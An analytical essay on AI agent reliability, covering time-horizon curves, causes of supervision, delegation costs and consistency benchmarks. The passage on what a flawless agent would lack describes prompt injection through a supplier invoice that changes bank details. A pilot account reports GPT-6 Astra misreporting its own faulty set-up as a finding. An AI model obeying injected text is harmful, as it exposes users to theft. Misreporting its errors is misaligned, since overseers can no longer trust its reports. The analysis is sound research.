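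But the same shape puts high reliability further away. The 99% horizon is about 69 times shorter than the 50% horizon at k = 1, or about six doublings. At k = 0.6 it is about 1,160 times shorter, or about ten doublings. If all horizons keep doubling every four months, the 99% horizon will reach a given length about two years after the 50% horizon does at k = 1, and about three years and five months after at k = 0.6. Each further nine of reliability would take about 22 months at k = 0.6, instead of 13 at k = 1.

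These results are consistent because METR measures the growth of the horizon, not the hazard. If a modest cut in the hazard can double the horizon, then a doubling every four months is evidence of only modest cuts. At k = 0.6, that doubling time implies that the hazard takes nearly seven months to halve.

### Easy tasks and hard tasks

All of this assumes that the hazard changes while an agent works. Zhao's objection that differences in difficulty between tasks can produce the same curve applies here too. Hamilton acknowledges that length and difficulty are almost impossible to separate in the data.

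The table shows success rates for a hypothetical agent whose tasks are half easy and half hard at every length. For each hour of human work, the agent has a constant 2% chance of failing on easy tasks and a constant 40% chance on hard ones.

| Task length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 98% | 60% | 79% |
| 4 hours | 92% | 13% | 53% |
| 8 hours | 85% | 2% | 43% |
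| 16 hours | 72% | almost 0 | 36% |

Nearly all the successes on longer tasks are on easy ones, so the chance of failure calculated from the last column alone falls from 21% in the first hour to less than 3% in the ninth. This drop could be mistaken for the agent becoming more reliable during a task.

METR's own results suggest that such a mixture explains much of the pattern. On about two-thirds of the tasks near its 50% horizon, GPT-5 either passed every run or failed every run. If it had a 50% chance of passing each run, only about 3% of the tasks would have produced six passes or six failures in six runs. Opus 4.6 showed a similar split on longer tasks. Of 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably, according to Cotra.

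Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models in October 2026. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the model passed every time or failed every time. If runs were independent and the time a task takes humans determined the chance of success, the share would have been about 60%, which is already high because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given model. Human time therefore leaves out a good deal of what makes a task hard for a particular model.

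Cotra suggests that human work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer, since a one-hour debugging job is hard to split up but a month-long project is often many smaller jobs joined together. If so, an hour of a long project would contain fewer steps that depend on everything before them, and success would fall more slowly with length even if the risk per dependent step stayed the same.

This doesn't prove that the hazard stays constant within a task, but the horizon curves alone provide little evidence that it falls. In several controlled tests, the error rate rose or held steady.

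How much a small reliability gain lengthens the horizon depends on which explanation is correct. Halving the hazard makes the horizon 3.2 times as long only if the hazard falls as each task proceeds. If the curve instead reflects a mixture of constant hazards, halving them doubles the horizon, whatever k the overall curve appears to have. The delay before the 99% horizon catches up is the same in both cases, because it depends only on the shape of the curve and how fast the horizons grow.

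When tasks are a mixture of easy and hard, users can get high reliability sooner by delegating only the easy ones. In the example above, the 99% horizon is a little over two minutes for all tasks but half an hour for the easy ones. An employer who could tell the two kinds apart in advance could delegate tasks about 13 times as long to the same agent with 99% reliability. The agent's past record on similar work would help identify the easy tasks, as would an ability to predict which tasks it will fail.

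Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed METR's results with a model that gives each task its own difficulty, and states in the full title that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. A later appendix distinguishes the success rate on a typical task of a given length from the average over all tasks of that length. The average includes unusually hard tasks, which have little effect at 50% but can dominate at 80% and even more at 99%. Someone choosing an agent for one familiar kind of job needs the typical-task rate, but someone planning to hand over a whole department's work needs the average, because that work includes the hard cases.

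### How firm the horizons are

Besides the doubts about the 99% horizon, the task lengths themselves are uncertain. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of experts' estimates fall within a factor of four. With this much noise, the longest recorded lengths are probably overestimates, which inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest agents. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25 to 40%. The same noise tends to lower 80% horizons, because a hard task mislabelled as short makes an agent look unreliable on easy tasks. Part of the measured gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may therefore come from errors in timing people, and correcting them would raise k.

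Including or excluding a few tasks also has a large effect. When Barry left out the tasks whose instructions and solutions were public, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and Barry suspects the model was simply good at a handful of optimisation problems.

The growth rate of time horizons is much more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human completion times through METR's whole calculation in November. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people could more than double or halve them. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger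 people, which could bias the doubling time as well.

Errors of this sort stretch or shrink all the horizons together, so they matter less for the gap between the 50% and 99% horizons. Nguyen and Fithian's most important result for high reliability is that tasks taking humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI models than tasks taking 2 minutes. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, and over most of the range difficulty rose with human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

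This barely changes the strongest agents' 50% horizons, which lie far above the flat stretch, but their 99% horizons probably lie in or below it. An agent might pass 99.1% of two-minute tasks and 98.9% of half-hour tasks. Its 99% horizon would then be between two minutes and half an hour, but an error of 0.2 percentage points in the success rates could move it outside that range. The share of half-hour tasks that such an agent fails is a more useful measure, and a tester can find it without fitting a curve.

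Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they see no reason for tasks longer than METR's old limit of about 30 hours to follow the same relation between time and difficulty. The longer tasks could be unusually easy or hard for their length, and the same horizon would then mean something different.

Figures from inside AI companies suggest much shorter horizons on everyday research. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), horizons at 80% success extrapolated from METR's plot are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports from its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough, because the METR figures are projections from a separate index of model ability and the companies chose their tasks differently. The gap is still larger than any of the corrections to METR's method, and about as large as the differences METR found between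 software and operating a computer by sight.

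## Whether unreliability or something else keeps agents supervised

The short horizons that OpenAI and Google report on their own research suggest that METR's tasks leave out something found in ordinary work. Naam adds that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's horizon on its own work grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's plot had predicted. Agents may make more errors on messy work. The rival view is that such errors are no longer the main problem, and that agents stay supervised because they judge badly when feedback is slow, lack context, don't learn on the job, obey malicious instructions and can't be held accountable for their mistakes.

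We can tell the two views apart by asking whether a company would still have a person watch an agent that got every routine step right. If it would, something other than routine errors keeps the agent supervised. A step is routine if a competent worker with the relevant information could quickly say whether it was right, as with changing a line of code or copying a figure. The test is limited to routine steps because "decide what the customer really needs" could otherwise count as a step. Every failure would then be a step error, and the test couldn't separate the two views.

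### What an agent without slips would still lack

Judgment is hard to train where feedback is slow. Developers have improved models' coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results that a program can score. According to Newsroom America, the method is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, but warned that it may have sped up less on work that is harder to verify.

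In the billing job, someone has to decide whether to reissue last year's misdated invoices, which could reopen accounts that customers have closed, or to correct only the new ones. No test can score that choice, and complaints about it may not arrive for months. An agent that executed every step correctly could still be carrying out a bad decision, so better per-step reliability would not reduce this limit.

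Perfect per-step reliability would solve only part of the problem of missing context. A programmer may know that one large customer has a spoken agreement about invoice dates, and an agent can't look up a fact that nobody wrote down. But agents also overlook facts that are in the files, and those failures would disappear. Giving an agent access to old emails and meeting notes could also help, without making any step more accurate.

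A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while it works, so an agent forgets a correction after the job unless someone saves it in notes that the agent rereads. A new employee may be slower than the agent in the first week but more useful by the third month. METR's time horizons don't show this disadvantage because they are based on how long tasks take people who are new to each project. An agent that made no slips would need fewer corrections, but someone would still have to explain the company's habits to it repeatedly.

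Better routine accuracy would hardly reduce the risk from malicious instructions. In an attack called prompt injection, a stranger hides commands in the web pages, emails or files that an agent reads. A supplier's invoice, for example, might contain a hidden instruction to change the bank details on file. An agent that follows instructions more accurately may even be easier to attack. Attackers can also keep trying. If each message has a one in 1,000 chance of fooling the agent, someone who sends 1,000 messages has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and will ask for something far more damaging than a random error would cause.

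Finally, when an invoice is wrong, customers want someone to correct it and pay for the damage. Nobody can sue or dismiss an agent, so its user or supplier has to take responsibility. That would still be true if agents were more reliable, but taking responsibility doesn't always require supervision. Companies already answer for lifts and payment systems that run without a person approving each action, partly because failures are rare enough to insure. Rarer errors would also make it cheaper to take responsibility for agents.

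### Tests of judgment

In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it focused on poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In an evaluation published in November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially more capable than Fable 5.1, an earlier Anthropic model, on tasks with verifiable results. METR still thought it unlikely that the new model could fully automate AI research and development.

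Kinniment and colleagues tested judgment more directly in their November update. Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations designed by models, and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had also used a set of rated conceptual arguments in its September tests of Claude Opus 5.5. Testers can compare a model's answers with such ratings, but in philosophy the ratings are themselves matters of judgment.

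Models are improving at evaluation design. METR describes newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models were "clearly below the bar". Both this and the staff's verdict can be true if a design can pass the bar and still not be worth using. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

Epoch AI tested models on five kinds of work its staff do regularly, including graphic design and research planning, and graded the output against the standards it expects of employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or revised the output of every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs returned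 no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

That mistake fits both views. Setting the limit was a routine step, and if the agent had got it right, there would have been nothing to misinterpret. But a careful researcher would have suspected the set-up after seeing more than a fifth of the runs come back empty, and knowing when to be suspicious takes judgment.

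*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models, including newer ones, and none met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models reached a contractor's standard in analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests that they may not review their own work reliably.

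Compounding alone could produce a high average score with no task up to standard. If a task had ten requirements and a model met each one independently 82% of the time, it would meet all ten only 14% of the time. But the failures were not spread evenly. In the October tests, Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment or picking up a style from examples. Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task from the tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

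Which model ranks higher depends on the kind of work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 206 expert tasks in 11 fields, from chip design to law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%, the reverse of their order in Epoch's results. The models' safety filters blocked some tasks, which lowered both scores.

The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

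Under the simple compounding formula, cutting the error rate to about a quarter would explain the whole rise from 2.5% to 41.3%, but better judgment could explain it too. A reader's comment under Hong and colleagues' article cites a breakdown of the 2025 failures, in which 45.6% involved work below professional standard and 35.7% involved incomplete or malformed files. The substandard work probably reflects a lack of skill or taste, while agents could have avoided many of the file failures by opening the files before delivering them. Scores on an index that depends a good deal on judgment rose sixteenfold in just over a year, so weak judgment is not a fixed limit either.

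### How companies use agents

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. They focused on the 86 survey respondents whose agents were in production or pilot use. Of the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent took at most 10 steps before a person stepped in, and 47% said fewer than five.

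Those limits are about what the compounding formula would suggest for an agent with 99% step accuracy, which completes 10 steps without an error 90% of the time. But the teams interviewed also gave other reasons for the limits, including the complexity of the problem, unpredictable planning and slow responses. Sixteen of the 20 teams fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. Only one let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment with rigorous automatic tests.

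Practitioners named reliability as the main obstacle. In the survey, 38% gave top priority to "core technical performance", which covers reliability, robustness and scalability, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. This is weaker support for the reliability view than it seems, because Pan and colleagues define reliability as the probability of operating without failure, which counts bad decisions as well as slips. In the interviews, some teams relied on experts to review output because they lacked good test sets. Others found that errors grew with task complexity, or had to limit what the agent did because of security and compliance rules in older systems.

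Slow feedback was also a problem. One team's agent prepared requests for insurance approval, and the team learned of mistakes only through later financial losses or delays for patients. The interviewed teams put quality ahead of security, partly because they had already made their agents safe by restricting them, for example to read-only access to data. Security can therefore limit what agents do even if few practitioners list it as their biggest worry. The answers also date from 2025 and come disproportionately from people in the researchers' professional networks, so they are better evidence of why teams restrict agents than of how many steps agents take today.

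Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records of what people did instead of asking them. A turn in Claude Code runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly as the number of users doubled.

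The growth in long turns was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users' trust and ambitions also matter, and describes a "deployment overhang", in which models can handle more autonomy than people give them. New users automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. But among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. One would expect this if unreliability had been a major reason for intervening.

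The best field evidence that something other than unreliability keeps agents supervised comes from the reasons work stops. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions by users and 500,000 completed turns. The table shows the most common reasons.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user choose between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it a technical detail it lacked | 32% |
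| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To find out what an unclear request meant | 13% | They could carry on without more help | 7% |
| To ask for a password or other access | 12% | They preferred to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Most of the reasons in the first column would exist even for an agent that never made errors. The largest group of interruptions is ambiguous because it includes both cases where the agent lacked context and cases where it made errors. Claude may also have stopped at the wrong moments or asked questions it could have answered itself.

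Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, although complex tasks probably produce more errors. One likely reason is that approving every action becomes impractical when there are many. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. These figures overrepresent actions in long jobs, but they fit the idea that agents spread first where their work is easy to check.

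Use has continued to grow. In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reports that users average 20 hours a week with the tool. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Gallup found in November that 16% of US employees use it daily, and McKinsey found in August that the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit had stayed at 37%. None of these figures shows what holds the rest back. A firm might keep agents supervised, or do without them, because of errors, poor access to its data or a lack of suitable work.

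### Long jobs with automatic checks

In July 2026, the software developer Jarred Sumner described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how Claude had translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, into the programming language Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines, and the work took 11 days with one engineer supervising. At one line a second, the engineer would have needed more than 13 hours a day to read the nearly 49,000 lines of old code translated daily.

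If Claude had translated one line in 10,000 wrongly and nothing had caught the errors, the new program would have contained about 54 faulty lines. Translation suits agents because the old program already defines the correct behavior. Tests can run both versions on the same input and compare the results, and the Rust compiler rejects many kinds of faulty code before it runs. Agents also need less judgment, because the original developers already decided what the program should do.

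This is strong evidence that an agent doesn't need near-perfect step accuracy to do a long job. It is weaker evidence about unsupervised work in general, because few jobs come with a complete working example of the answer. The tests also miss some situations, and faults in those can remain in the finished program.

Companies also release agents without such checks when they expect users to tolerate some mistakes. OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as able to fill in online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. On December 2, 2026, according to Fortune, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can send email and make purchases through the accounts that a user connects. A user can fix a clumsy calendar entry in a minute but can't recall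 an email sent to the wrong person, so a success rate that is acceptable for managing a calendar can be far too low for sending email.

### What reliability is good enough

A short calculation shows when delegation pays. Suppose a job costs H to do by hand, one run of the agent costs c, and reviewing the result costs v. Someone tries the agent once and does the job by hand if the review finds a failure. If s is the chance of success, the average cost is c + v + (1 − s)H, which is less than H when:

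s > (c + v) / H

If runs are independent, retrying until one succeeds costs (c + v)/s on average, which gives the same threshold. But agents tend to fail the same tasks every time, so giving up after one or two attempts is often better.

Whether an unreliable agent is useful depends on how long its work takes to review. For example, a programmer paid $75 an hour might do a job in four hours, for $300, while a run of the agent costs $5. If automatic tests do the reviewing at almost no cost, the agent is worth trying even if it succeeds only 2% of the time. If a person has to review the work for an hour at the same rate, the agent has to succeed 27% of the time, and with three hours of review, 77%.

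Dropping the review is a separate decision. Suppose the review catches every failure, and an unnoticed failure adds a loss of L compared with one that the reviewer catches. The review then prevents an average loss of (1 − s)L, so it stops being worthwhile when the failure rate, 1 − s, falls below v/L. The table gives the success rate above which the programmer should stop reviewing.

| Extra cost of an unnoticed failure | One-hour review ($75) | Ten-minute review ($12.50) |
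|---|---|---|
| $300 | 75% | 96% |
| $3,000 | 97.5% | 99.6% |
| $30,000 | 99.75% | 99.96% |
| $300,000 | 99.975% | 99.996% |

Each tenfold rise in the cost of an unnoticed failure requires a tenfold drop in the failure rate before the agent can work unsupervised. An agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours and a constant hazard completes about 76% of four-hour jobs. That is more than enough to make it worth using with a one-hour review, and just enough to skip the review if an unnoticed failure costs $300. If the failure costs $3,000, the agent needs a 50% horizon of about 110 hours before the review can be skipped. An agent can therefore be very useful long before it is reliable enough to work unsupervised.

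Quick reviews cost little, so they make less reliable agents worth using and remain worthwhile at higher success rates. Careless reviews have the opposite effects. If the one-hour review catches only half of the failures, and each unnoticed failure costs $3,000, the review stops being worthwhile at a success rate of 95% instead of 97.5%. Some agents may therefore end up unsupervised because their reviewers stopped paying attention, even if the agents became no more reliable.

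### Where reliability is the limit

Routine errors are most clearly the main reason agents need supervision when the work has many simple steps and a clear standard of success, but no quick way to find mistakes. Examples include moving customer records between systems and preparing insurance paperwork. Checking every entry against its source may take a person nearly as long as doing the work from scratch. If an unnoticed mistake would also do serious damage, an agent needs several nines of reliability before it can work alone, and each cut in the error rate lets it do longer jobs unsupervised.

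Agents can already work for days with mediocre per-step accuracy where good automatic tests exist, as in the Bun rewrite. Fewer errors would still save computing time and leave fewer faults for the tests to miss. When agents choose a research direction or design an evaluation, judgment limits them more than per-step reliability does, and an agent could make every edit and calculation correctly and still produce something nobody wants. Agents that handle payments or read messages from strangers need both low error rates and protection against attack, so reducing errors alone would not make them safe to leave unsupervised.

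Many jobs contain several of these kinds of work. In the billing job, tests can cover most of the two hundred edits, but reading the customers' contracts depends on the agent's routine accuracy, and someone has to decide what to do about the old invoices. At 99% step accuracy with no automatic tests, the programmer needed about twenty reviews. If the agent got every routine step right, two conversations might be enough, one about what to do with last year's invoices and another before the corrected ones go out to customers.

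## Whether reliability improves by itself as models become more capable

The effect of user demand for more reliable AI assistants depends on whether ordinary training makes models more reliable as it makes them more capable. If it does, agents will need less supervision whatever users ask for, and work aimed at reliability will add little. That work could make much more difference if reliability lags behind capability.

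### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University ran the broadest test so far. They took their idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where good average performance is not enough, and divided it into four dimensions and twelve metrics, with each metric scored from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Metrics | Result in recent models |
|---|---|---|
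| Consistency | Same outcome, same mix of actions, same order of actions, same cost | Outcomes still vary from run to run |
| Robustness | Tool failures, changed data formats, reworded instructions | First two near the maximum, rewording still a problem for many |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Calibration better, discrimination mixed |
| Safety | Keeping to rules, severity of violations | Fewer violations |

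The score for "same outcome" is (2q − 1)², where q is the agent's success rate on a task, so a task it always or never solves scores 1. The score for reworded instructions is accuracy after rewording divided by accuracy before, capped at 1, so an agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. Discrimination is measured over all possible pairs of one success and one failure, as the share in which the agent was more confident about the success. Guessing would score 0.5.

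The Brier metric is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. An agent that is 90% confident loses 0.81 on a task it fails and 0.01 on one it completes. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier metric for predictability. The score excludes safety because a good average could hide a rare catastrophe.

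The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest. The models worked on 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing and file handling, and on 26 of the 50 airline customer-service tasks in τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors. Agents attempted each task five times under normal conditions. They were also tested with reworded instructions, changed data formats and tools that failed with a probability of 20%, and they rated their own confidence after finishing.

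Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another try. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Newer models, especially Claude models, were better at estimating how often they would succeed, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which tasks they would fail, and some were worse.

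### What the slow gains show

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that never fails is perfectly consistent, but they argue that current models are far from perfect accuracy and that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. Until models reach perfect accuracy, two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how easy they are to use safely. For example, if an agent always fails the same tasks, its user can avoid giving it those tasks.

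Part of the slow progress comes from how the score works. Most models are already near the maximum on two of the three robustness metrics, so those can hardly rise. The consistency metric also scores reliable failure as highly as reliable success. A model scores 1 on a task if it always or never solves it, and 0 if it solves it half the time. As models improve on hard tasks, their consistency can therefore fall before it rises.

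Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to larger models having more ways to approach a task, but some of the smaller models' consistency may come from failing the same tasks every time. The researchers give this second explanation for models that were more consistent on GAIA's harder questions.

The Brier metric tends to err in the other direction. Suppose an agent reports the same confidence on every task, and that confidence equals its true success rate. It scores 0.76 at 60% accuracy and 0.91 at 90%, though in both cases its confidence doesn't distinguish the tasks it will fail from those it will complete. Above 50%, rising accuracy raises the predictability score even if the agent gets no better at predicting which tasks it will fail. Because this bias inflates gains in reliability, it is harder to dismiss the finding that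 overall reliability rose only slightly. The τ-bench results are less certain than those from GAIA, because each of the 26 tasks accounts for nearly 4% of the score.

In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write that autonomous work in high-stakes settings needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and that they don't think agents built on language models are on track to reach that. They note that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in three years. They reject that projection because, like Karpathy, they expect each additional nine of reliability (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) to be about as hard as the last.

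### Succeeding on every try

An older measure avoids giving credit for reliable failure. τ-bench introduced pass^k in 2024 as the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k tries at the same task, averaged over tasks. If q is the chance of success on one task and the tries are independent:

pass^k = average of qᵏ over all tasks

An agent's pass^k is the chance that it succeeds on all k tries at a task. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of single tries. If it has a 90% chance on every task, its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%. If it always solves 90% of tasks and always fails the rest, its pass^8 is 90%. The gap between average success and pass^k shows how unpredictable an agent is.

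Results on models released later in 2026 are more encouraging than those in the Princeton study. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave agents 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. The table sorts the tasks by how often each model solved them.

| Model | Average success | Always solved | Sometimes solved | Never solved |
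|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 70 | 215 | 222 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same average accuracy, but Opus 5 solved almost twice as many tasks on all 20 tries. GPT-6 Astra had a slightly lower average than its predecessor, GPT-5.6-sol, but solved nearly three times as many tasks on all 20 tries. Consistency can therefore improve when average accuracy doesn't, though it doesn't improve with every release, since GPT-5.6-sol was less consistent than the older GPT-5.4. A language model played the customer and its wording varied between tries, so the scores reflect robustness to wording as well as consistency.

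Which model is more useful depends on whether someone can check the result and undo a failure. If every failure could be detected and undone, GPT-5.6-sol could eventually complete 440 of the tasks by retrying, and GPT-6 Astra only 360. When failures can't be detected or undone, Astra is the safer choice, because an agent that has refunded the wrong customer, for example, can't fix the mistake by trying again.

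More capable models were also more consistent in *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), a test of 19 models on 467 tasks that involve calling online services. Every model solved between 85% and 92% of the tasks at least once in five tries, but the share solved on all five tries ranged from 42% to 86%. The leading models' success rates on all five tries were only 2 to 4 percentage points below their average success rates, while the gap for the small GPT-5.4 mini was 26 points.

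This differs from Princeton's finding about small models, probably because of the tasks. Wan and colleagues included a basic task only if a mid-level model had solved it at least three times in ten, which removed most of the tasks that a small model would fail every time. Small models solve the remaining tasks sometimes, and large models solve them nearly always. On harder tasks, large models may be the ones that succeed only sometimes. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), coding agents' scores were two to three times lower when a task counted only if they solved it on all three tries rather than on at least one.

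Consistency also varies a lot between models and kinds of task. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that when agents repeated the same 50 tasks, results varied on 18% of them for a GPT model and on 46% for Claude Sonnet. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests decisions in multi-stage data analysis, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three tries of every "stop" task it solved at least once. However, 11 of the 13 agents did not solve any "divert" task on all three tries.

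### Harder surroundings

The robustness scores in the Princeton study may be near-perfect because the tests were mild. Rabanser and colleagues say the disruptions they tested are only some of those agents meet in practice. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares each task in a clean environment with versions that have added hazards, using more than 200,000 runs by 16 models. When hazards were combined, the five models that did best in the clean environment fell about 47 points, from 92.9% to 46.3%, while the five weakest fell about 25 points.

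Strong models started with higher success rates, so their larger drop doesn't mean that capability makes agents fragile. But success without hazards was a poor predictor of success with them. GPT-6 Astra rose from fifth place to first when hazards were added.

The paper also separates tasks that a model could no longer solve in any of four tries from those it still solved on some tries. For every model given four tries, the tasks it could no longer solve at all accounted for more of the drop in performance. GPT-5.6-sol solved 93% of clean tasks on a single try, but only 44% of hazardous ones even with four tries. A lack of robustness in this sense is mostly a lack of ability in unfamiliar conditions, which better general training might fix but retries would not.

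### Why METR's horizons can still grow together

METR's 50% and 80% horizons have grown at almost the same rate, but reliability could still be lagging. A horizon depends only on average success at tasks of a given length, and that average doesn't show whether an agent repeats its successes or can predict when it will fail.

Suppose one model solves the same 60 of 100 one-hour tasks on every run, and its successor has an 80% chance of solving each of the 100. The successor reaches an 80% time horizon of one hour, which the older model did not, but the consistency score falls from 1 to 0.36.

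The Princeton study also used fixed benchmarks, while horizons measure success on tasks that get longer as models improve. For a job of fixed length, a longer horizon means higher reliability. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months and the hazard is constant, a job that an agent completes in 50% of attempts today would be completed in about 92% of attempts a year from now.

A company that always gives its agents the same job could therefore get much of the reliability it wants by waiting for more capable models, but one that assigns longer jobs with each new model would keep seeing the old failure rate, because the shape parameter has not improved and high-reliability horizons remain as far behind as before. Waiting may also help less with failures that have little to do with a job's length. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) finds uneven reliability even on elementary prompts that need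 only one reply.

### Correlating reliability with capability

We can test directly whether a desirable property comes with capability by comparing many models on both. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) did this in *Safetywashing* to find out which AI safety benchmarks measure something other than general ability. They collected the models' scores on a dozen ability tests, such as mathematics and general knowledge, and used principal component analysis to combine them into the one weighted score that best captured the differences between models. This capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores among 26 chat models. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

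Ren and colleagues compared models' accuracy on a test with their calibration on the same test, and found that the correlation depended on the calibration metric. Calibration error, the typical gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy at that confidence, had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy in chat models. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.955. Its formula combines calibration error with a second term that shrinks as a model becomes very accurate, so a model can improve its Brier score by getting more answers right, even if its calibration doesn't improve. Ren and colleagues therefore advise against using it to compare the calibration of different models. The Princeton study uses a Brier metric in its overall score, but it also reports calibration and discrimination separately, and those are better evidence of how well a model's confidence predicts its failures.

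Results for robustness were also mixed. Resistance to typing errors and reworded sentences correlated with capability at 0.66 on one benchmark. More capable models tended to be less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards (correlations between −0.28 and −0.43).

These were 2024 models, but later work mostly agrees on calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) finds little or no correlation between accuracy and calibration error, except that the error can fall as models approach perfect accuracy. It also cites earlier studies of models that hadn't yet been trained to act as assistants, in which larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Ren and colleagues found that training models to act as assistants made calibration worse on average.

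Correlations can't show whether reliability would improve without demand for it, because companies may already train for it. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers deliberately improved calibration and safety in recent models, but they can't confirm this because the training methods are secret. GPT-6 Astra could be consistent for the same reason. If so, some of the reliability that seems to come with capability is already a response to customer demand.

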